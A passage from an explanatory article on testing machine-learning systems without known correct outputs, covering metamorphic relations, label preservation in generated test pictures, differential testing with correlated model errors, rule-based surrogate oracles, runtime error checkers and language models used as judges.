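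The comparison on recorded data poorly predicted which alterations would make the car fail in the drives. Simulated raindrops on the camera changed the steering far more on average than a filter that emphasises edges (a mean squared difference of 0.80 against 0.10). Yet the car finished the route with the strongest raindrops and collided after 96% of the route with the strongest filter. Randomly removing lidar points made the software lose about 26% of the obstacles it had found before, but the car still finished. Bursts of lidar noise made the software lose less than 4% of them, but the car failed at all three strengths. The results come from 119 drives, roughly two for each alteration that ran fast enough to use on the road, so chance may explain some of the mismatches.

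An average can hide a dangerous change in steering. Changing the white balance of the pictures barely changed the steering on average, but at one moment it moved the steering command by about a sixth of a turn of the wheel. Steering errors on the road also affect later inputs, because they change what the car's camera records next. In the lidar tests, parked cars briefly vanished and reappeared, and Lambertenghi and colleagues think this kept the planning software from settling on a path. A relation that compares one pair of outputs at a time can't capture these effects over time.

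Testers in a moving car can only use simulations that run quickly enough. One existing simulation of snow took about 36 seconds per point cloud, but the limit in the car was 0.2 seconds. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote a rougher version that took less than 2 milliseconds.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole procedure with several AI models. A language model turns traffic rules into relations, such as "if a red light appears at an intersection, the car should slow down". Another model describes a recorded scene so that the software can choose a relation that fits it. An image editor then makes the change specified in the relation, and a video generator turns the edited picture into a short video.

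The six driving networks tested violated the automated relations in 9% to 28% of cases, depending on the network and on whether the recordings came from Germany or California. For nine relations written by people, the violation rate was 5% to 16%. A higher rate can come from harder tests or from worse ones, so it doesn't establish that the automated relations were better. When 15 licensed drivers judged a sample, they agreed with the test result in 66.2% of cases. In one case, a network satisfied the relation by slowing down for a red light, but the drivers expected it to stop.

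Producing the follow-up inputs was harder than writing the relations. Automatic checks accepted only 41% of the altered German scenes and 48% of the Californian ones, mostly because the requested change didn't show up properly.

### Where relations come from

Many relations come from knowledge of the task. The sine identity comes from a textbook, the lidar relation from Baidu's description of its software, and the rule about red lights from traffic law. Testers can also borrow relations from catalogues. Terragni's group went through 1,024 papers on language processing and collected 191 relations for 24 tasks. A borrowed relation still has to fit the specification. For example, rewording a text shouldn't change its topic, but it may well change the grade from a model that marks writing style.

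Language models now write relations too. Liang and colleagues had three models propose relations for each traffic rule, using only road types, changes and reactions from a fixed list. They kept the proposal that did best on three yes-or-no questions about its consistency. Three experts then rated whether each relation matched its rule, and agreed or strongly agreed that it did in 93.3% of ratings for German rules and 94.4% for California rules.

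Given the rule that drivers must not exceed a posted limit, a model derived the relation that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears. That is wrong for a car already travelling at 40 km/h. Another relation required a car to keep its current speed at a green light, so a car waiting at the light would stay stopped. Both relations become reasonable if the tester restricts the source inputs to cars above the limit in the first case and moving cars in the second. Liang and colleagues rely on their software to choose such scenes.

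Models did less well without a written rule to start from. In *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models existing test programs and project documents, and asked for relations that conventional software libraries should satisfy. The researchers checked all 3,475 relations by hand and found 77.3% applicable. The models then wrote 12,351 test programs based on relations, but only 50.4% compiled and ran properly. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since it is easier for a relation to match a traffic rule than to be true of a program. Still, testers should expect some generated relations to be bad.

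A few unsound relations can make most of the reported violations false. Suppose a model writes 100 relations, of which 95 are sound, and a tester applies each to 1,000 inputs. If the system under test violates the sound relations 2% of the time, they produce 1,900 violations. If correct outputs violate the other five 80% of the time, those five produce 4,000, so about two thirds of the reports are false. Reading a few violations from each relation would catch most of these false reports, because an unsound relation tends to fail for the same reason every time.

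## How reliable are metamorphic tests in practice?

A metamorphic relation that is sound in theory can still produce wrong verdicts when software applies it to thousands of inputs. Suppose a tester asks a language model "What is the capital of Chile?", asks again with a misspelling, and expects the same answer both times. If the misspelling makes the question unreadable, a different answer may be reasonable. If the comparison software treats "Santiago" and "It is Santiago de Chile" as different answers, it reports a false failure. And if the model answers "Valparaíso" both times, the test passes even though both answers are wrong.

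A bad change to the input or a bad comparison of the outputs usually causes a false alarm, but either can also hide an error. Suppose a program alters a picture of a handwritten 5 so much that it becomes a 6, and the model labels both pictures "5". The test passes because the labels match, although the second label is wrong. Similarly, an overly lenient comparison might accept "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" as the same answer.

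### Half a million tests of language models

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni measured how often these problems occur. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 with 36 of the 191 relations they had collected from earlier papers. The models did four tasks: answering questions about a short text, deciding whether one statement follows from another, scoring how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. Each task had 1,000 inputs, and there were 561,267 tests in total. Ordinary code made the simple changes to the inputs, such as swapping letters or adding an unrelated sentence. Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, even though it was also being tested.

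On average, 18% of tests violated the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest rate (14%) and Hermes 2 the highest (21%). The rate varied far more between relations, from almost zero to 80%. One relation with hardly any violations applies to pairs of statements and requires that if a model answers that A implies B and B implies C, it must not answer that A contradicts C. This rules out only one of three possible answers, so a model can be wrong and still pass. The 80% rate came from swapping two names in a one-way relationship, such as employer and employee, which should reverse the answer.

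Zheng and colleagues explain that a relation misses failures if it is too loose and raises false alarms if it is too strict. But a high violation rate doesn't by itself show that a relation is too strict. When Cho, Ruberto and Terragni checked violations by hand, the name-swapping relation was among those with few false alarms.

The datasets already had labels, so the researchers could compare each verdict with the label for the source input:

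| | Source output matches the label | Source output differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. According to the labels, 37% of source outputs were wrong, and nearly three quarters of those still satisfied the relation. About a third of the passing tests had a wrong source output, so a pass was weak evidence that the model was right. In 11% of tests, the source output matched its label but the relation was violated. Any error in these tests must be in the follow-up output, which had no label. A labelled test set can't reveal such errors, but some of these violations were false alarms.

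The 27% figure probably overstates how many errors the tests missed. In the relation-naming task, several answers could be right for one input, and the researchers picked one at random as the label. These labels marked 87% of source outputs as wrong, partly because models sometimes named a different correct relation. In the other three tasks, 13% to 23% of tests had a wrong source output that satisfied the metamorphic relation. The tests still missed most errors in these tasks. For questions about a text, the labels marked 24% of source outputs as wrong, and the metamorphic relation held for most of those, or 21% of all tests.

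### How many violations were genuine?

Three researchers judged a sample of violations by hand and found that about 62% were genuine. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results. The sample included three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so a combination with 50 violations counted as much as one with 5,000. The 62% is therefore an average over combinations, and the share among all violations could be quite different. Suppose one combination produces 800 violations, 90% of them genuine, and another produces 50, 30% of them genuine. The average of the two rates is 60%, but 735 of the 850 violations (86%) are genuine.

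In *LLMORPH*, a paper on the software they built for these tests, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) report false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of language software reported rates from 0% to 57%, with the highest in translation. Large language models don't seem to have made the problem worse.

The most common cause of false alarms was the change to the input. Software sometimes changed the input too much, such as by turning "capital" into "apitpul" in the question about Chile. It could also change the input too little when the relation called for a different answer. Whether a change is harmless can also depend on the task. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" doesn't change what a question means, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the review's score.

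Comparing free-text answers caused most of the other false alarms. The software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the two lists were. Answers scoring above 0.8 counted as the same, and those scoring below 0.4 as different. Terragni concedes that this score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because two answers that both meant "unknown" received too low a similarity score. In the relation-naming task, 24% arose because the two answers differed but were both right, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relation to Charles I.

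Changing the thresholds to reduce false alarms increases the number of missed violations, and vice versa. The researchers chose thresholds that kept 75% of the genuine violations in a preliminary sample, accepting the loss of the rest to avoid more false alarms. A fixed list of answers avoids this problem. When the models had to choose one of three answers about a pair of statements, the software could compare their answers exactly, and the comparison caused no false alarms. This won't work for a summary or a letter, but a tester can often redesign other tasks this way, for example by asking for a date, or by converting "not stated" and "I can't tell" to "unknown" before comparing.

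Even a genuine violation can be hard to interpret. In an example from Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o received a sentence explaining that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and had to name a feature that glaciers form. It answered "unknown", then answered "cirque" after the software added random spaces. Cho and colleagues count the second answer as the error because, they say, glaciers form in cirques and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve cirques, so the answer is wrong only because the prompt told the model to use nothing but the text.

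### Alarms that repeat

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni then ran all 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Counting the original run, 28% of them failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems too optimistic, because the other 38% failed in at most half the runs, and a developer who tried to reproduce one of those failures would often see the test pass. The researchers reran only tests that had failed, so the reruns don't show how many errors the first run missed by chance.

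Genuine violations and false alarms were about equally likely to fail all ten runs, at 21% and 23%. The rate was 46% for false alarms caused by a bad change to the input, but at most 11% for those caused by a bad comparison of free-text answers. If the change makes a question unreadable, it is unreadable in every run, whereas a model may word its answer differently the next time and satisfy the comparison. Ranking alarms by how often they repeated would therefore put spoiled inputs near the top.

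Cho and colleagues suggest ranking violations by the type of relation and by the similarity score. The type of relation is probably more useful, since false-alarm rates varied so much between relations. A tester could check 20 violations of each relation and then start with the relations that had the highest share of genuine errors. A tester who reviewed 200 violations would find about 180 errors if 90% were genuine, but only 60 if 30% were. A relation with many false alarms may still be the only one that reveals a particular kind of error, so it is worth continuing to check a few of its violations.

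### Newer models and stricter changes

The models in that study are now old. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six later ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. Newer models have overtaken these too, but the study is a useful check on whether better models and more careful changes solve the problem.

The models had to judge from a set of premises whether a conclusion was true, false or impossible to determine. To keep the right answer the same, Zhou and colleagues used logical laws to turn the formula behind a sentence into an equivalent one, then translated that into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Other changes reordered the premises, replaced meaningful words with abstract symbols, or added a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one".

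Each model received 3,091 pairs of inputs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet violated the relations least often (20.8%) and DeepSeek Reasoner most often (29.4%). Reordering or repeating premises caused violations in 16% of cases on average. The rate was 33% when symbols replaced words and 34% when the conclusion changed. In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarising program to be true, then answered "unknown" when the same argument used abstract symbols.

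False alarms were rare. In a sample of 360 violations, Zhou and colleagues found four in which the English translation had changed the meaning and one in which their software had misread the model's output, a rate of 1.4%. However, GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 violations it flagged. If it missed a problem in 5% of the other 306, the true rate would be about 5.6%. That is still far lower than 38%, so formal laws seem to be an effective way to limit changes. The fixed list of three answers must have helped too. But few tasks have such laws; for example, no theorem guarantees that an edited X-ray still shows the same disease.

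Stricter changes also don't help when both answers are wrong. GPT-5.2 got both answers right in 56.8% of pairs, violated the relation in 26.8%, and gave the same wrong answer twice in the remaining 16.4%. More than a fifth of the pairs that passed therefore contained two errors. Across the six models, the relations missed between 50% and 71% of the wrong answers to source inputs.

### Pictures that turn into something else

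Riccio and Tonella, who defined a valid input as one that a person can confidently label, tested whether the usual ways of altering pictures keep the label correct, a property called label preservation. They studied test generators, which are programs that alter a picture with a known label until a classifier changes its answer. The generators report the result as a failure, on the assumption that the original label still applies.

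The study compared five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels directly. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal values from which a generative model produces a picture. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves the points that control their shape. All the digit tests started from a picture of a 5, and all the photograph tests from a picture of a pizza. Each generator produced 100 pictures for each digit task and 20 for the photograph task.

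Riccio and Tonella then asked 220 people on an online marketplace to label the pictures. Two people judged each picture, and the researchers left out those on which they disagreed. The table gives the share of valid pictures that kept their original label:

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs of pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
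| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | not tested |

For house numbers, the average was only 38%. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house numbers to be valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, and most had become another digit. If a picture now shows a 1 and the classifier labels it "1", the classifier is right, but the generator reports a failure.

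Searching for failures makes this problem worse. A program that keeps altering a picture of a 5 until the classifier's output changes will tend to collect pictures whose correct label has also changed, because turning the 5 into something else is an easy way to change a good classifier's output.

The same bias affects tests that don't search for failures. Suppose a program alters 1,000 pictures and 990 of them keep their label. If the model is wrong on 2% of those 990, the test reports about 20 genuine errors. If the model correctly recognises what nine of the other ten pictures now show, the test also reports nine false alarms. Almost a third of the reports are false, although 99% of the alterations preserved the label.

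*DILLEMA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a picture's caption and has an image generator redraw the picture to match. Human assessors found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen results kept their label. This rate is much better than the one Riccio and Tonella found, but the sample was drawn from all the altered pictures, not only those on which a classifier changed its answer. In driving scenes, the new pictures kept every vehicle but only 11 of the 13 pedestrians on whom the assessors agreed. A detector that reports no pedestrian where one of the other two had been may be right.

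### Can software filter out the bad pictures?

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic filters, DAIV and SelfOracle. Each uses a network trained to compress and rebuild the pictures in the classifier's training data. The network tends to rebuild unfamiliar pictures badly, so the filter rejects a picture when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

On average, the filters agreed with people about a picture's validity 78% of the time. A filter that accepted everything would have agreed with them more often, because people judged close to 90% of the pictures valid. DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people found valid, apparently because their backgrounds were no longer completely black, and accepted all 18 that people found invalid. Both filters accepted every altered photograph, including four from Sinvad in which people saw no real object.

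A more accurate filter of this kind would still miss the main problem with the house numbers. It checks whether a picture resembles the training data, and a clear picture of a 1 does, even if it started as a 5. Asking a person which digit each reported failure shows would catch both problems. This takes less work than labelling every altered picture, because only the failures need checking.

Cho and colleagues suggest that some false alarms matter less if developers use the violations directly for further training. That may be true when a crude comparison flags two good answers as inconsistent, but it seems wrong when the transformation has spoiled the input, because training on the original label would teach a classifier to call a 1 a 5.

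### Better image generators and smaller changes

Image generators have improved since, but label preservation is still uneven. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) used the same search method to compare three kinds of generative model and had 364 people judge the results. The most advanced was a diffusion model, which produces a picture by gradually removing noise. When the search began with small changes, 93% of the diffusion model's valid pizza pictures kept their label, compared with 58% of its valid house numbers and 49% of its valid teddy bears.

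Evidence is mixed on whether limiting the size of the changes helps preserve labels. Maryam and colleagues ran every search twice, the second time with a starting step ten times as large. With the larger step, label preservation fell in eight of the 15 comparisons and rose in seven. Among the larger samples, it fell most for the diffusion model's house numbers, from 58% to 18%. However, the search doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, so a run that began with small changes could end with large ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of strictly limiting the total change to the final picture.

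*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) reports a more direct test that limited a generator's internal values to a narrower range. Without the limit, assessors accepted 11 of 25 altered handwritten digits (44%) as examples of the original digit, compared with 80% under a moderate limit. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, acceptance fell slightly under an even tighter limit. Only two assessors took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

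*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents a generator that penalises differences from the original picture while it searches for a failure. Human raters judged that 79% of its pictures still showed the original object, compared with 46% and 29% for two other generators. The comparison is based on only 20 usable sets of answers, and the raters agreed only moderately. The 46% figure is especially uncertain because that generator could handle only two of the ten kinds of object.

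It seems worth limiting how far the transformed picture may differ from the original, but this excludes larger changes that a model will meet in use. A car's detector, for example, has to recognize a pedestrian in a heavy coat as well as one whose picture differs by a few pixels. When tests include larger changes, people need to check the failures.

### Errors that both outputs share

Even with better changes and comparisons, a metamorphic test can't reveal an error that the model makes on both the original and the changed input. Testing more relations can help, because an error that persists after one change may not persist after another. If each relation misses 70% of errors independently, three relations together miss 0.7³, or about 34%. In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent. A model that has wrongly learned that Valparaíso is Chile's capital will probably repeat the error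 whether the tester misspells the question, paraphrases it or adds a sentence about the weather.

Zhou and colleagues propose testing each input with several equivalent versions and combining changes. Including relations that require a different answer should also help. If the question changes from the capital of Chile to the capital of Peru, "Valparaíso" can't be right both times. But a model that answers "Valparaíso" for Chile and "Lima" for Peru still passes, even though Chile's capital is Santiago.

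Finding the remaining errors requires an independent source of correct answers. Cho and colleagues suggest using metamorphic violations to choose which inputs people should label. This focuses labelling on likely errors but misses inputs on which the model is consistently wrong, so a tester should also label a random sample of the tests that passed. For GPT-5.2, about 22 of every 100 passing logic-puzzle tests would turn out to have both answers wrong, so even a small sample would reveal the problem.

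### Comparing one version with the next

False alarms matter less if a team only wants to know whether a model has changed. Terragni recommends running the same relations whenever the model, the prompt or the conditions of use change, and tracking the violation rate. Suppose the rate across 10,000 independent pairs of inputs rises from 18% to 20% after an update. Chance alone would give a difference with a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points, so a rise of two points almost certainly reflects a real change. The team should keep the follow-up inputs fixed, because if software writes new paraphrases each time, they may change the rate even when nothing else has changed.

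It is harder to tell whether the change is for the better. A classifier that improves at reading house numbers will notice more often that a supposed 5 has become a 1, which increases the number of false alarms. A model can also become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek Reasoner with three prompts that show this clearly:

| Prompt | Violation rate | Source answers right | Same wrong answer twice |
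|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 20.7% | 61.8% | 29.4% |
| Reason step by step | 29.4% | 72.4% | 13.9% |
| Reason step by step, with worked examples | 20.5% | 81.8% | 9.8% |

Accuracy rose by about ten points with the second prompt and again with the third. A team watching only the violation rate would have concluded that the second prompt made performance worse and the third only restored it to its starting level. Running a few hundred labelled inputs alongside the metamorphic tests would have been enough to show the improvement.

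## Can another model supply the expected output?

A tester who has no label for an input can run a second model on it and compare the two outputs. The second model acts as a pseudo-oracle, the remedy that Davis and Weyuker proposed for conventional programs. Differential testing extends the idea to any number of systems by running them all on one input and treating disagreement as a sign of error. The tester does not alter the input, so there is no risk of spoiling it. The comparison can also catch errors that metamorphic tests miss. If one model names Valparaíso as Chile's capital however the question is worded, another will probably answer "Santiago".

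If two models disagree on an input that has only one acceptable output, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Even if they agree, both may be making the same error. Marijan and Gotlieb point out that DeepXplore, an early tool for comparing neural networks, misses an error if all the networks make it.

### The cost of shared errors

Suppose the tested model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs, or 5%, and a second model gives the same wrong answer on 30 of them. Comparing their answers can expose only the other 20 errors. If the second model also makes 20 errors on inputs that the tested model gets right, the two disagree on 40 inputs, and the tested model is wrong on only half of those. They agree on the remaining 960 inputs, including the 30 that both get wrong.

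Differential testing would work much better if models made errors independently. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs would both be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, so disagreement would expose at least 95% of the tested model's errors.

Some engineers once relied on this assumption for conventional software. They proposed testing safety-critical programs by running two separately written versions on many inputs and accepting any output on which both agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more and checked the results against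 a trusted 28th version.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. Programs from different universities also failed on the same tests, so a shared teacher can't explain the result.

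The programmers seem to have made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which must be 0° or 180°. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson counted versions as failing together even if their wrong outputs differed, so comparing the outputs might still have caught some of these failures.

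### Do current models err independently?

Language models often learn from similar text, which is another reason they share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

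Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers in MMLU's key. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as sharing an error. These cases make up a larger share of the recorded errors of accurate models, because those models make fewer real errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, give limited support for using another model to supply the expected output. For each pair among 38 models, they compared agreement on wrong answers with how often the other models converged on a wrong answer to the same question. They also measured how similarly each pair wrote by checking how much better the models' texts compressed together than separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most similarly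 and 0.086 for the least similar. A second model that writes differently may therefore help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. Choosing one whose answers differ in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a tester without labels couldn't have known which model that was. Some of the hardest questions were unfair because they were about documents the models hadn't been given.

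Agreement between models is much better evidence that an answer is correct when wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models solve each problem separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of a sample from MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and on 3.0% of GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. They never did so on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a number.

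In a simple version of Liu's model, one wrong answer is especially tempting, and a model that errs chooses it with probability s. The chance that M models all give this wrong answer is then

P(all M are wrong) × s^M.

Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 20% of questions. If s is 0.9, they all give the tempting answer on about 13% of questions. If s is 0.3, they do so on only 0.16%. Liu attributes the high MMLU-Pro figure to its multiple-choice format, but that can't fully explain it, because GPQA offers only four options and had a lower figure. Still, it makes sense to ask models for a number rather than a choice from a list when the task allows it.

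Forecasting is a harder case. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For the same reason, agreement among forecasters is weak evidence that they are right.

### Rules in place of a second model

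A tester can also check outputs against rules. *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (Guerriero, 2020) calls a set of such rules a test oracle surrogate. For a self-driving car, one rule might be that the software fails if it chooses a speed above 0.1 km/h while the proximity alarm is on. The tester can apply this rule without knowing the ideal speed.

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, developed a version for image classifiers that combines three kinds of rules:

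- Experts write rules about the input. If a camera points at a garden, for example, "airplane" can't be the right label.
- Software learns rules from the training images. It might find that a certain combination of light and dark pixels nearly always means a 1, and report a failure if the network labels such an image "7".
- Software also learns which patterns in the network's output probabilities usually accompany correct answers. Guerriero's earlier paper proposes using the activity of the network's internal units in the same way.

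An output fails if it violates any rule. Guerriero and colleagues compared this surrogate with a majority vote of three networks and with SelfChecker, a tool that examines a network's internal layers. They tested 12 small networks on four image collections. The networks for handwritten digits made about 40 errors per 1,000 images on average. At that error rate, the results for one of them correspond to:

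| Method | Errors found, of 40 | False alarms | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three networks | 20 | 4 | 2.4% |
| Surrogate | 31 | 7 | 3.8% |
| SelfChecker | 32 | 51 | 8.3% |

The surrogate's estimate is close to the true 4% because its 7 false alarms nearly offset the 9 errors it missed. The estimate is useful for judging accuracy, but it doesn't help find those 9 errors. The vote missed half the errors because all three networks had learned from the same training images, but its alarms were the most reliable, with 20 of 24 identifying real errors.

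Across all 12 networks, the surrogate caught 61% to 84% of errors and wrongly flagged 0.8% to 46% of correct outputs. The vote caught 29% to 50% of errors and wrongly flagged at most 5% of correct outputs.

These results make the surrogate look better than it is, because its expert rules relied on the tester already knowing which group of classes each image belonged to, which is part of the label. For digits, the groups depended on whether the digit has straight lines, curves or both. For one set of photographs, they were animals and everything else. A team that knows which form or camera an image came from may also know its group, but many teams won't. Without the expert rules, the surrogate caught only 13% of the errors on digits, though it caught 58% to 72% on the other collections, where the networks made far more errors.

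Guerriero's 2020 trial shows how the choice of method can bias an accuracy estimate. For a digit-recognition network with an accuracy of about 96%, the surrogate gave an estimate of about 92%, and a vote among three networks gave nearly 99%. Guerriero prefers the underestimate, which is sensible when the estimate is used to decide whether a network is safe enough to use.

### Predicting errors during use

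SelfChecker is designed to run alongside a network in operation, where an alarm can pass a doubtful input to a person. The tool first records the pattern of activity in each internal layer for each class in the training data. For a new image, it checks several selected layers and finds the class that best matches each layer's activity. If most of these layers match a class other than the network's final answer, it raises an alarm.

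In Guerriero and colleagues' tests, SelfChecker caught 72% to 89% of errors and raised false alarms on 0.5% to 45% of correct outputs. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, reran it on its original network for small photographs, where it caught 64% of errors and raised false alarms on 3% of correct outputs. It worked much less consistently on other data. Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify the software to run it on tables of numbers, such as bank records, where it flagged every output of one network and caught none of another's errors.

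They had similar trouble with two other checkers. DeepInfer needed changes before it would run. It caught 89% of errors on the photographs but wrongly flagged 27% of correct outputs. Prophecy caught only 5% of errors on the photographs until the researchers trained it on a more balanced set of right and wrong outputs. A team should therefore test a checker on its own model and labelled inputs before relying on it.

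A checker that learns from the training data can also learn the errors in that data. Guerriero and colleagues swapped the labels of 2 and 7 in a digit network's training data. The surrogate performed better than SelfChecker because its expert rules put 2 and 7 in different groups. When they swapped 6 and 8, which the rules put in the same group, both methods performed poorly.

### Language models as judges

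Simple comparison of outputs doesn't work for summaries and other free text, so developers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is acceptable or which of two answers is better.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of pairs of answers. On average, the judges chose the answer labeled better in 92% of 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, but in only 71% of 300 pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Some of the disagreements with the PKU-SafeRLHF labels may be legitimate differences of opinion.

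The three judges come from different companies, but on RewardBench they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues express the lost information as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Here it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average judge. Adding weaker judges made the errors less alike but didn't improve the vote on these pairs.

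Treating each vote as separate evidence can also make a small difference between two systems look convincing. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges vote on sets of 100 pairs, which produced 1,000 votes per set. For one type of question, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of sets, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Judges also have biases. Some favour an answer because of where it appears, which is why Hossain and colleagues randomised the order of each pair. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key can inflate the scores of other models from the same company. A model is an especially poor judge of its own work. Liu had a model produce 12 solutions to each problem and then score them. Choosing the highest-scoring solution was less accurate on five of seven benchmarks than taking the model's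 most common answer, and clearly better on none.

The question put to the judge also matters. The Colombian study included 737 questions that required written answers, with reference answers from lawyers. When a judge rated how directly each answer addressed its question, Qwen 2.5 72B came first, although it ranked twelfth of 15 on the multiple-choice questions. When two judges instead rated how well the facts in each answer matched the lawyers' reference, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning hardly distinguished the models, with scores from 0.699 to 0.717.

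A judge model can score answers more easily with a reference answer, because it only has to compare two texts and doesn't need legal knowledge. The expected output then comes from the lawyer, and the model only applies it. This still saves a lot of work, since the judges used 737 references to score 11,055 answers from 15 models.

### When the judge is weaker than the tested model

Without a reference answer, a model used as a judge may reject a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Kim and colleagues showed this in a simple case by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for other models. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones.

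Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions. A better model is right on all of those and on half of the rest, so its true accuracy is 90%. It gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 6% of questions and a different wrong answer on 4%. The judge accepts 80% + 6% = 86% of the model's answers. The 14% it rejects consists of 10 points of right answers and 4 points of wrong ones, so most of the errors it reports are its own mistakes.

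Now suppose a weaker model is right on 60% of the questions, all of which the judge also gets right, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on another 12%. Its measured accuracy is 72%. The true gap between the two models is 30 points, but the measured gap is 14.

This is a serious limitation when testing the strongest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. It matters less when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A weak judge can run a program to see whether it sorts a list correctly, even if it couldn't have written the program.

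### Correcting a judge with a labelled sample

People can measure a judge's bias on a small random sample of outputs. Suppose a judge flags 8% of 100,000 outputs as errors. On a random sample of 1,000 of them, the judge flags 9% and people find errors in 11%. The judge has understated the error rate in the sample by 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the outputs is

8% + (11% − 9%) = 10%.

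The estimate is lower than the 11% that people found because the judge flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the whole set, where it flags 8%. The correction uses the judge's flags on the unlabelled outputs to account for this difference. It doesn't require the judge to be accurate, because a random sample also includes the judge's typical mistakes.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that in the sample, people find 30 errors that the judge missed, and the judge flags 10 outputs that people accept. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points, compared with 0.99 for the 11% estimate from human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the judge would take about 2,500 human labels. If people instead found 60 errors that the judge missed, and the judge wrongly flagged 40 outputs, the standard error would be 1.0 points, so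 using the judge would not make the estimate more precise.

The correction applies only to the model and judge that produced the sample. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and tested model separately, since a judge can overrate one model and underrate another. Developers therefore need a new sample when they retrain the model or change the judge. The corrected rate also depends on the human labels being correct, and it doesn't show which of the other 99,000 outputs are wrong.

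Hossain and colleagues use small labelled sets to choose how to combine several judges' votes. With 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims, their method chose a plain majority vote every time. A tester with few labels may get more from correcting the error rate than from looking for a better way to combine the votes.

### Which outputs should people label?

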